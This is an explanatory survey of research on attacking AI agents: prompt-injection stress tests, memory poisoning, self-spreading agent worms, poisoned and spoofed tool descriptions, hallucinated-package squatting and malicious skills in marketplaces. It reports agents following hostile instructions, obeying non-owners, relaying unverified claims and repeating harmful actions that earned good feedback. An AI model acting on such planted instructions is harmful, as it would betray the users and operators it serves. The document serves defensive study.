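A fixed set of attacks tests a model against known methods. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, Shade, which improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. For Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then used it to make 200 attempts per scenario against the current ones. Gray Swan later trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the percentage of all attempts that succeeded with thinking on, and the number of scenarios in which the stronger version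 succeeded at least once despite probes, which are filters that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, probes on | Scenarios broken, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 19.47 | 15.76 | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 12.80 | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 34.09 | 39 of 40 |
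| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 18.21 | 40 of 40 |

Opus 5 had the second-best result against the earlier attacker and the worst against the stronger one, before probes were added. A ranking based on weak attacks may therefore be a poor predictor of which model will best resist strong ones. The probes blocked most individual attempts for three of the four models, but an attacker with 200 tries still got through at least once in nearly every scenario.

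These high rates come from a stress test. The stronger Shade attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios that Gray Swan used to test it, and a real attacker would seldom know the target so well or be able to fail 199 times unnoticed. Anthropic calls the threat model highly permissive for these reasons, but plans to make the stronger attacker its main coding test.

Part of Fable 5.1's result comes from another safeguard, Anthropic's cyber classifier, which is meant to stop people from misusing Claude for hacking. In the stronger test, the classifier passed about 64% of requests to the older Opus 4.8, which was easier to hijack. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 might not have resisted all the attacks alone, however, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous ones.

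Thinking did not consistently help either. With thinking off, the stronger Shade's success rate rose from 19.47% to 40.30% against Sonnet 5 but fell from 90.93% to 84.94% against Opus 5. The July card's "without thinking" figures for Claude 5 models in Shade tests are unreliable because a configuration error left thinking on, and the September card corrects them.

Shade did much worse against agents that operate a computer through the screen. It made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and succeeded in 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, 5 of 2,800 against Opus 5 and 2.50% of attempts against Fable 5. On the fixed benchmark, by contrast, screen-based work was Fable 5.1's weakest area. The two tests use different attacks and scenarios, so neither is enough to show which kind of work is safer.

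Anthropic also tests agents that browse the web, using attacks that professional attackers wrote and that worked on Claude Opus 4.7. It ran these attacks on newer models in 110 environments, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1, 21 of them after a fallback to an older model. With auto mode on, none succeeded. Zero successes in 1,100 independent attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, but ten attempts in the same environment are not independent. Also, nobody had designed the attacks to get past auto mode.

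*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure of the year, an average success rate of up to 93.9%, from tests of four agent frameworks, including Codex and Claude Code. Its automated attacker had much more control than those in the experiments above, because it wrote the user's messages as well as altering tool results and could change its approach from turn to turn. A program then checked the files and accounts to confirm that the harm had happened, which is better evidence than an agent's own report. But an attacker who can write as the user has already got past the main obstacle in indirect injection, so the 93.9% doesn't measure the same risk as the rates above.

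### From test rates to real exposure

An agent's risk depends on both how many hostile pages it encounters and how often the attacks work, but nearly all of these tests measure only the second. In the competition, Gray Swan wrote the conversation up to the point where the agent reads the planted text. In the browsing test, Anthropic selected environments in which the model always encounters the attack.

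Giving an agent wider access mainly changes how many hostile pages it encounters. The tests can't show whether an agent that chooses its own sources would avoid dubious sites or click on whatever an attacker had placed high in the search results. Surveys that count hostile pages on the live web give only a rough idea of how often an agent would encounter one.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to estimate how often this happens in its general behavioural audits. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of the effect's size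 or direction. The audits are not injection tests, so the 43% can't be used to correct the rates above, but it is a reason to doubt that an agent facing imitation tools and an obviously planted email will act exactly as it would in someone's real inbox.

Publication also changes the results. Developers can train against attacks they have seen, which lowers the attack success rate on the old benchmark without necessarily helping against new attacks. Attackers can study the same results. Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition every quarter with new scenarios, and Anthropic no longer compares models that were targets of the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model work better on it. Both steps keep the figures more current, but a rate measured in any one month still covers only the attacks known at the time.

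### Memory that weakens refusals without an attacker

Stored memory can make an agent less safe even if nobody has tampered with the memory. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises its past attempts as strategies and rereads them later. The agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and worked through three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of ordinary software repairs. The researchers then used the RedCode-Gen benchmark to ask it to write harmful programs.

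| | Before it had memories | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the harmful request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced the harmful result | 0.6% | 20.6% |

These memories were the agent's own notes on fixing software, not text planted by an attacker, and the model itself had not changed. The testers made the harmful requests directly, so "attack success" here means that the agent did something harmful when asked, not that hidden text had hijacked it. In the remaining 25% of cases after the three rounds, the agent neither refused nor produced a result that counted as harmful.

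Possible explanations are that advice on solving programming problems pushes the model towards solving whatever problem it gets, or that a long prompt of any kind weakens the effect of its safety training. A comparison with irrelevant notes of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. The result also comes from one model in one harness, so it shows that a fall of 45 percentage points can happen, but not that it usually does.

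A second experiment in the study tested whether agents learn harmful behavior from past feedback. The researchers wrote histories of past actions and customer feedback for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They placed these in the memory of agents running on seven different models, then gave the agents new requests. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, even though this harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent that had learned patients liked reassurance told someone who had been shot to try deep breathing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least.

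Here the researchers chose what the agent remembered, as an attacker with access to the memory could. The histories contained only a record of what had seemed to work, so a filter that looks for planted instructions would have found nothing. Shao and colleagues saw similar behaviour when a simulated customer service agent built up its memories over 100 rounds of conversation. An attacker might therefore get the same effect by acting as a customer and consistently rewarding the wrong action, though the study did not test that.

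### Memories that an attacker plants

In memory poisoning, an attacker puts false or hostile entries into an agent's memory. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AgentPoison* on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent for health records. Their entries were meant to take effect only when a later request contained a trigger the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although the attacker had written less than 0.1% of the stored entries. The agents' ordinary performance fell by less than 1%, so an operator who checked only that would have seen little sign of the attack.

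That experiment assumes the attacker can write to the memory directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*. Their attacker was an ordinary user who could only ask the agent questions and read its answers. The attacker chose questions that led the agent to store hostile records, which later affected its answers to other users. This attack works only if several people share one memory, so keeping a separate memory for each user should block it. Separate memories would not help if the agent copied hostile material from a web page into the victim's own memory.

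The three kinds of study measure different things, so their percentages can't be ranked. Shao and colleagues measured how memories with no hostile content affect responses to openly harmful requests. The two poisoning studies measured whether hostile memories can corrupt the response to a harmless request. An agent could have both problems, and a defence that authenticates each entry would address only the second, because genuine notes the agent wrote about its own work would pass the check.

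Planted memories also last longer than planted web pages. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish injection that arrives through a retrieved document from injection that persists in memory, even though the words may be the same. An agent may read a page once, but it can load the same memory at the start of every session. If a stored entry had an independent 1% chance of working each time, it would have a 39% chance of working at least once in 50 sessions. Real sessions are not independent, so the figure would probably be lower. The attacker doesn't have to do anything after planting the memory, and deleting the original page doesn't remove it.

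### Messages that spread between agents

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agent security mostly from 2022 to 2025, found that defences for single models were well established but research on risks from interacting agents was still largely exploratory. Anthropic says its automated behavioural audit for Mythos 5.1 also has relatively thin coverage of situations with several agents.

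Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic had another of its models compare a draft of the alignment assessment with internal records. The reviewing model found reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 could pass on its subagents' claims to the user without verifying them. A hostile page that deceives one subagent may therefore deceive the user too, even if the main agent would have doubted the page had it read it.

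A hostile message can spread more seriously when it gets each recipient to send it on. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) demonstrated this in *Here Comes The AI Worm* with AI email assistants in a test environment. A single hostile email could make an assistant leak personal data or send spam, and copy the hostile text into its own outgoing messages, without anyone having to click on anything.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated the same process on a much larger scale in *Agent Smith*, with up to one million agents that talked to each other in random pairs. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that accepts images. The researchers put one altered image into one agent's memory. It spread exponentially from agent to agent until nearly all of them behaved harmfully, with no further action by the attacker. But all the agents were copies of the same weak model, so an image that worked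 on one worked on the rest. A real network would contain different models, and some would resist.

Whether such an attack spreads or dies out depends on R, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises before someone stops it or clears its memory. If each agent writes to ten others and each message has a 5% chance of compromising its recipient, R is 0.5 and an outbreak reaches two agents on average, including the first. If the chance is 20%, R is 2, and the tenth round of messages alone could compromise about 1,000 agents. Halving the number of contacts reduces R as much as halving the success rate. An agent that adds communication channels on its own therefore raises R for the whole network, even if it is no easier to fool.

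Gu and colleagues derived such a condition for their simulation. The attack dies out if agents recover fast enough relative to the rate at which they infect each other. They left open how to build a practical defence that meets this condition. Lee and Tiwari (2024) tried a simpler measure in *Prompt Infection*. They labelled messages so that a model could tell when text came from another agent. Combined with other safeguards, the labels greatly reduced the spread. A defence that only lowers the attack's success rate can still stop an outbreak if it brings R below 1. But the test used older models and attackers who had not trained against the labels.

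*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom than any of these simulations. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some in good faith and some as attackers. The paper describes eleven cases, including agents obeying people other than their owners and unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. Case studies like these show what can go wrong but not how often, because there is no total number of attempts to compare the failures against.

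In one case involving both memory and messages, someone who was not the agent's owner persuaded it to co-write a set of rules with them and keep a link to the document in its memory. That person later edited the document to add hostile instructions. The agent followed some of them and shared the document with another agent. A check when the agent saved the link would have found nothing wrong, because the hostile instructions had not been added yet.

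## Experiments on agents that choose, install and build tools

To add a tool, an agent has to find, choose, install and use it, and may keep it for later tasks. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time. As in the injection tests, they usually supply the hostile material themselves, so the results don't show how often an agent would come across it.

### Choosing between tools

An agent usually knows a tool only by its name, its description and the inputs it accepts, and the tool's developer writes all three. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models requests that one tool could handle and offered two copies of that tool with different descriptions. When one description had an extra sentence that praised the tool and urged the model to use it, GPT-4.1 used that copy more than seven times as often as the other. Adding a claim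 that the tool was actively maintained raised its use to about four times the other copy's.

The order in which tools were listed also affected which one the model used. When a tool was listed twice with identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders. Nobody runs both orders outside a test, so a registry's ranking of search results may also determine which tool an agent uses.

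Such preferences can arise without an attacker. *BiasBusters* (2025), a benchmark that offers models equivalent tools, also found that models favour some tools over others and often don't explain their choice. Someone who reads an agent's reasoning afterwards may therefore not learn why it picked a particular tool.

An attacker can exploit these preferences by publishing a copy of a useful tool, with a hidden extra function. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) used a language model to write descriptions for such copies and counted how often agents picked the copy over the genuine tool. GPT-5 picked the copy in 92.1% of test cases on one dataset and 90.1% on another, compared with 50% for a random choice. In another test, where three genuine tools could do the job, the agent picked the copy 75.9% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

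People would have struggled to spot the copies. When Dai and colleagues asked participants to rank six descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious), the disguised descriptions averaged 4.00 and the genuine ones 4.03. On one of the datasets, none of five automated detectors flagged more than 4.25% of the disguised descriptions. But the researchers built no harmful tools, so the 92% measures how often an attacker would get a chance to do harm, not the harm itself.

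### Poisoned descriptions

Tool poisoning means hiding hostile instructions or code in a tool, its description or its output. A poisoned description can work even if the agent never uses the tool, because the harness puts every tool's description into the model's context.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 1,348 cases built on 45 real MCP servers. Each case added one tool with a poisoned description and gave the agent an ordinary request. The attack succeeded if the agent used one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the instructions in that description, such as reading a private key. Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded in an average of 36.5% of valid responses, with a maximum of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in less than 3% of cases.

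These rates understate how often the descriptions influenced the agents. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the agent called the poisoned tool. Wang and colleagues counted this as a failure because the attack was meant to leave that tool unused.

Wang and colleagues examined the calls that agents requested but did not confirm that any would have caused harm. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran real tools, planted a secret in the agent's files, and set up a server to receive stolen data. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 configurations. Eleven of the configurations used a framework, which is a software library for building agents. Of the 9,215 runs that gave a result, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks.

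The secret reached the researchers' server in only 255 runs (2.8%). In another 487, the agent contacted the server but did not send the secret. In about half of the successful attacks, the agent passed the server's address to a dummy tool that could not send anything. A real attacker's tool could have sent the secret, so the 2.8% figure probably underestimates theft. But the 22.9% success rate also includes 290 runs in which the agent only read a planted file.

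None of the frameworks checks tool descriptions for hostile instructions. The attacks succeeded between 23% and 26% of the time in nine of the 12 configurations. Pydantic AI (16.6%) and AG2 (4.6%) had lower rates by accident. Pydantic AI refuses to load two tools with the same name, which blocked some of the attacks, and AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Shaikh and Montaruli reported the weakness to four vendors in five disclosures, and the vendors rejected all five. The main defence is therefore the model, and models differ greatly in how well they resist these attacks.

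| Model | Successful attacks, % of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7 |

MCPTox and this study used different attacks and counted success differently, so the fall from 36.5% in MCPTox to 22.9% here is not evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, with 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% here. For this model, the differences in method had a larger effect than the differences between most of the models in the table.

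The researchers also relied largely on published attack techniques and didn't adapt them to each model. Gray Swan's tests with a stronger automated attacker showed that a model that resists familiar attacks may do badly against an attacker trained to beat it. Recognising an attack doesn't always stop a model from complying with it. In 4 of the 10 successful attacks on Sonnet 5, the model described the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

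### Installing packages that do not exist

Coding models sometimes name software packages that don't exist. Anyone can register an unused name on the main public registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If an attacker registers a name that models tend to generate, an agent that tries to install the package will get the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Spracklen and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of how often models name packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found that an average of 5.2% of package references from commercial models, and 21.7% of those from open models, were to nonexistent packages. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0%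 of their package references were to packages that did not exist, and the rate for the open model, DeepSeek, was no longer far above the others.

The best of the newer models did about as well as the best model of 2024, at 3.6%, but the comparison is rough. Churilov checked the new results against the live registries and removed several kinds of false alarm, such as correct code in which a package's internal name differs from its install name. This cut every model's rate by about a fifth. The 2024 figures have not been corrected in the same way, so the older models' true rates may be lower.

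All five models had 104 invented names in common, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. But few people seem to be registering such names. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months, and at least one of these packages contained malware. If common and rare invented names were equally likely to be registered, roughly 1 in 2,000 package mentions would point to a name registered in that time. Attackers would presumably choose the common names, which would raise the risk.

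Churilov's list of the names that all five models invent became public by accident in April 2026, which made it possible to test whether publication attracts attackers. Publication had no detectable effect, but the comparison was small. It could have detected a rise from 1% to about 10.5%, but would probably have missed a doubling.

An agent could check that a package exists before installing it, but that check fails once somebody has registered the wrong name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong names from small models running on a developer's own machine already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Churilov's rates leave out names that were already registered when the model produced them, so they miss most of this problem. The models in that study also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malware the registries later removed.

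In *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), six models asked for the address of a code repository invented one 92.4% of the time when the repository was published in 2025, but only 0.9% of the time when it was from before 2019, probably because the older addresses were in their training data. In 27% of the queries about recent repositories, the models gave an address that an outsider could have claimed. An agent that searches the web could look up the right address, so these rates apply mainly to agents that rely on the model's memory.

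*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested coding agents that follow installation instructions in a project's documentation. The agents were much better at catching suspicious package names than suspicious sources, and they installed from untrusted registries almost every time. The same models detected the attacks when the researchers asked them to check, so they had the relevant knowledge but did not use it unprompted.

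Agents also choose risky packages when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes that agents and people made to the packages their projects depend on. Agents chose versions with already known vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time. Agents scored −98 on the study's measure of net security impact, while people scored +1,316. People may have made more of the updates meant to fix known flaws, so the gap doesn't prove that an agent would do worse on the same job.

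### Using skills from strangers

Skills make the problem harder, because a skill consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) added hostile instructions to 23 otherwise useful skills. Some of the instructions were plainly harmful, such as one to delete files. On a single try, agents carried out between 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of the plainly harmful instructions.

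Other instructions were harmful only in some circumstances. For example, backing up each document to an outside server is reasonable if the server belongs to the user's company but is theft if it belongs to a stranger. Without guidance, three models carried out an average of 46.8% of such instructions. When a security policy forbade the action, they still carried out 26.1%. Under the same policy, the rate rose to 43.7% if the attacker could also write one sentence of the skill's short description, which the harness loads at the start of a session.

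Attacks also succeeded more often when the harmful part was in a script that came with the skill instead of in the instructions. The success rate rose from 53.7% to 62.8% for the plainly harmful attacks and from 53.8% to 71.8% for the others. The agent often ran the script without reading it first.

Schmotz and colleagues then asked models to review skills before use. The models recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills and rejected most of the hostile ones. But most models also rejected skills whose unusual instructions the operator had explicitly authorised. As with the emailed refund request, the text alone isn't enough to judge whether the instructions are safe, because that depends on who owns the server.

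A malicious skill can also replace a function the agent already has. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Taming OpenClaw* on OpenClaw, an agent that people control through messaging apps. With the malicious skill in place, an ordinary request produced the output the attacker had chosen, and the user saw no sign that a different skill had answered. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but doesn't include a success rate.

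### Judging outside code

In their study of self-changing agents, Shao and colleagues tested whether an agent would notice malicious code before turning it into a tool. They inserted harmful code into eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 malicious samples. They converted each project to text, gave it to the model as if the agent had found it online, and recorded whether the model refused to package it as a tool.

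The best of the six models, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.3% of the samples. The often-quoted acceptance rate of 93% is this model's result. GPT-4o refused 0.27%, or 1 sample in 371.

When the researchers told the model to assess the project's safety first and refuse to package it if it was unsafe, Qwen3-235B's refusals rose from 7.3% to 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2.7% to 68.5%. As with the installation instructions, the models could recognise many of the threats but didn't check for them unless prompted. Even with the safety prompt, they accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. The experiment included no safe projects, so it can't show how many of those the prompt would make an agent reject.

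Asking an agent to inspect code is itself risky, because the agent has to read what an attacker may have written. In *Friendly Fire* (2026), Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a research institute, asked agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to check an untrusted codebase for security problems. Instructions hidden in the material led the agents to run the attacker's code on the user's machine, despite the agents' built-in safeguards.

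AI Now concludes that such flaws cannot be fixed in the model and advises against using AI agents in cyber defence and other sensitive work. The demonstration is too limited to support that conclusion. It is one proof of concept with no success rate, and it shows that the safeguards failed against this attack, but not that every safeguard must fail. The result also depends on what the agent can do. In Shao and colleagues' test, the model only had to accept or refuse a project. An attacker could still trick such a reviewer into approving bad code, but could not use it to run commands unless it had a way to run them.

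### Tools that agents build and keep

Agents can also create a weakness without any attacker. Shao and colleagues gave 25 pairs of similar tasks to agents built on eight models. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to make a tool, such as one for unpacking archive files. In the second, the agent could reuse the tool in a situation that called for more care, such as unpacking an archive that might come from an attacker. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent had acted safely.

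The agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. The 76% given in the study's summary is the worst result, not the average. Each model was tested on 25 cases, so the best and worst differ by only five cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own results, possibly too leniently.

About half of the unsafe cases came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest came from an agent using a sound tool carelessly. In a separate demonstration, an agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records and later used it on medical records. The tool did not remove patients' ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify someone.

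An accidental flaw of this kind differs from the planted code in the 371 samples. Nobody has tried to hide it, so a scanner for common programming errors has a fair chance of finding it, and it does no harm until someone supplies the wrong input. An attacker who plants a flaw knows where it is and can disguise it, for instance by keeping it inactive during a trial run. The 76% and the 93% therefore can't be added or ranked. Shao and colleagues recommend scanning new tools and reviewing them again before reuse, but tested neither measure. The safety prompt they tested applied only to outside code.

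Saved skills can spread harm from one task to another. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran agents through sequences of 21 tasks, nine of them written by an attacker. After every three tasks, the agent could save what it had learned as skills, and the researchers erased everything else between tasks. They then gave the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. A clean agent handled all the harmless tasks safely, so any harm in the new session had to come from the saved skills.

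One experiment covered 21 combinations of four agent harnesses and several methods for saving skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into a new session. In one example, a user had an agent set up a routine that sent private configuration files to an outside address, and the agent saved the routine as a standard procedure. Much later, when asked for the standard setup, the agent sent the files again, although the request didn't mention sending them.

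Saving skills also improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 of the combinations, so a developer who measured only usefulness would have had good reason to enable it. Adding one check when the agent saved a skill and another when it retrieved one cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, and the attacker had unusual influence, writing nine of an agent's first 18 tasks. The experiment is good evidence that saved skills can lead to harm in later sessions, but the rates would probably be lower for an agent that mostly works for honest users.

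### Whether more capable models vet better

Early evidence suggested that reasoning makes models more vulnerable to attack. Wang and colleagues found that switching it on raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 23.7% to 58.5% for Qwen3-32B. They attribute the increase to better instruction following, which also makes a model more likely to follow hostile instructions. Model size had a less consistent effect. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B was more resistant than both the 8B and 32B models.

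Results from 2026 depend more on who made the model. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against Anthropic's newer models and 12% to 15% of the time against its two older ones. They succeeded twice as often against Mistral's newer large model as against its predecessor. Greater capability evidently doesn't guarantee better vetting, since Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Sonnet 4.5 on poisoned descriptions and on hostile skills (8.5% against 46.3%), and it invented fewer package names than Sonnet 4.6. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation for such differences is developers' investment in safety training.

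Recent models have been tested less on other abilities. All the models in Shao and colleagues' tool experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. A model that has learned to ignore hostile instructions in a description may still miss malicious code in a large project, so the low rates for Claude Fable 5 are no substitute for a new test of code review. There is also little evidence that newer models choose tools more carefully. Qwen3.8-27B, from 2026, picked Dai and colleagues' disguised copies 75% of the time on both datasets, compared with 78% to 79% for the older Qwen3-32B.

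A more capable agent may also try more tools, and the extra exposure can cancel out its better resistance, as it can when agents read more pages. None of these experiments let agents search freely through a registry containing hostile tools and counted how many tools they added and how many of those were hostile. Without such an experiment, it is unclear whether an agent's lower failure rate per tool makes its user safer overall.

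## Surveys of public tool marketplaces and of the web

Researchers have tried to count the hostile tools and pages that an agent might find in public marketplaces and large web archives. For skills, the results range from a fraction of a percent to more than 40%, largely because some surveys count vulnerable skills and others count malicious ones. A vulnerable tool has a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as a server with no password protection, but its developer usually meant no harm, whereas the developer of a malicious tool intended it to do harm.

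### Skills

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports security vulnerabilities in 26.1% of 31,132 skills collected from two community marketplaces in December 2025. Its method could not separate deliberate attacks from developers' mistakes, so the figure is weak evidence of how many skills were malicious.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, looked for deliberate attacks among 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces in January 2026. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two researchers then independently reviewed these 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of all the skills and 3.7% of those flagged.

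One publisher made 54.1% of the malicious skills, and without that publisher the rate would have been about 0.07%. Most of the hostile features (84.2%) were in the skills' written instructions, where a scanner that examines only code would miss them. The marketplaces removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

The true rate was probably higher than 0.16%. Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample of 413 flagged skills that they had not confirmed, and found missed attacks in 1.9% of them. If the other unconfirmed skills were similar, the overall rate would be about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that had not fired during the one-minute test. The rate would be about 4% if all of those were malicious, but they did not count them as attacks.

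Scanners can give very different results for the same marketplace. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and compared the scanners that marketplaces use. The share of skills flagged ranged from 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner. The scanners with the lowest and highest rates covered different marketplaces, but this probably explains little of the gap, because a Cisco scanner that the researchers ran on both marketplaces flagged 14.0% of skills on one and 16.7% on the other. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills; at least one flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

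Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many alarms were false because scanners look at a skill without the project it belongs to. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had both flagged, they used a language model to compare the skill with its project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two reviewers inspected 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged them all harmless. The 0.52% is a share of flagged cases, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.16% of all skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

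The comparison also left out ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, because its skills have no surrounding GitHub project to check. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, counted 386 malicious skills published there between January 31 and February 2, all using the same control server. Bitdefender, a security company, estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the first few weeks of the year were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. A single campaign can therefore change the share of malicious skills in a marketplace within days.

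The largest count comes from the security company ESET (2026), which analysed about 900,000 skills between March and May and classified 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the malicious count grew from about 600 and the suspicious count from about 10,000 during this period. The number of skills was also growing quickly, so these increases don't show that the share of malicious skills rose.

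Some of the skills ESET counted are tools for attackers, such as skills that use password-stealing programs. An agent that loaded one by accident might be in danger, but a skill offered openly to criminals is a different threat from one disguised as a calculator. ESET also found supposed security skills that were harmless but did not work, which could leave users thinking they were protected.

| Survey | Skills collected | Sample | What it counted | Share |
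|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | December 2025 | 31,132 | Skills with a vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | 98,380 | Malicious skills that two reviewers confirmed | 0.16% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Early 2026 | 56,695 | Skills flagged by the scanner with the fewest alarms | 3.8% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Early 2026 | 14,244 | Skills flagged by the scanner with the most alarms | 41.9% |
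| ESET | March to May 2026 | About 900,000 | Suspicious skills | 2.8% |
| ESET | March to May 2026 | About 900,000 | Malicious skills | 0.3% |

### MCP servers

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official public registry of MCP servers in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, and Kraishan could obtain code for 14,353 of them. A scanner checked the code for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness and flagged 11.1% of those servers for at least one serious weakness.

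Kraishan then checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and corrected the rate for each kind of weakness by multiplying it by the share of checked findings that were real. The scanner flagged 9.57% of servers for accepting connections without proper authentication, and 30 of the 42 such findings checked were real, so the corrected rate is 6.8%. For flaws that could let an outsider run commands, only 7 of 42 were real, which reduces the rate from 1.06% to 0.18%. The corrected total for serious weaknesses is about 7.6%. One person did all the checking, so these corrections may reflect that person's judgement.

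The scanner found no tool poisoning, although experiments have shown that poisoned tool descriptions can work well against some models. Kraishan calculates that the true rate of openly worded poisoning is at most 0.027%. This bound assumes that the scanner could read the tool descriptions of all 14,353 servers, but it recovered descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories. Using that number in the same formula raises the upper limit to about 0.09%. Either way, an agent that picked a server from this registry was much more likely to get a carelessly built one than an openly poisoned one. The scanner could still have missed disguised poisoning.

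Servers already running on the internet are harder to count. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 active MCP servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them for vulnerabilities. The number it could confirm fell by more than a third between two searches within 72 hours. The paper also cites a May estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses, so the sample covers only a small part of what an agent might reach.

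### Approved skills that later changed

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that a skill can pass review and still give agents instructions that no reviewer has seen. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, reconstructs the experiment from AIR's report and GitHub records. The skill offered to build a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. It was competently written and contained no malicious code, but it sent the agent for setup instructions to a documentation page that appeared to be Google's and that AIR controlled.

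AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and Nvidia, marked the skill as safe. AIR then put new instructions on the page. They only collected the user's email address, but a criminal could have used the same method to install malware. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

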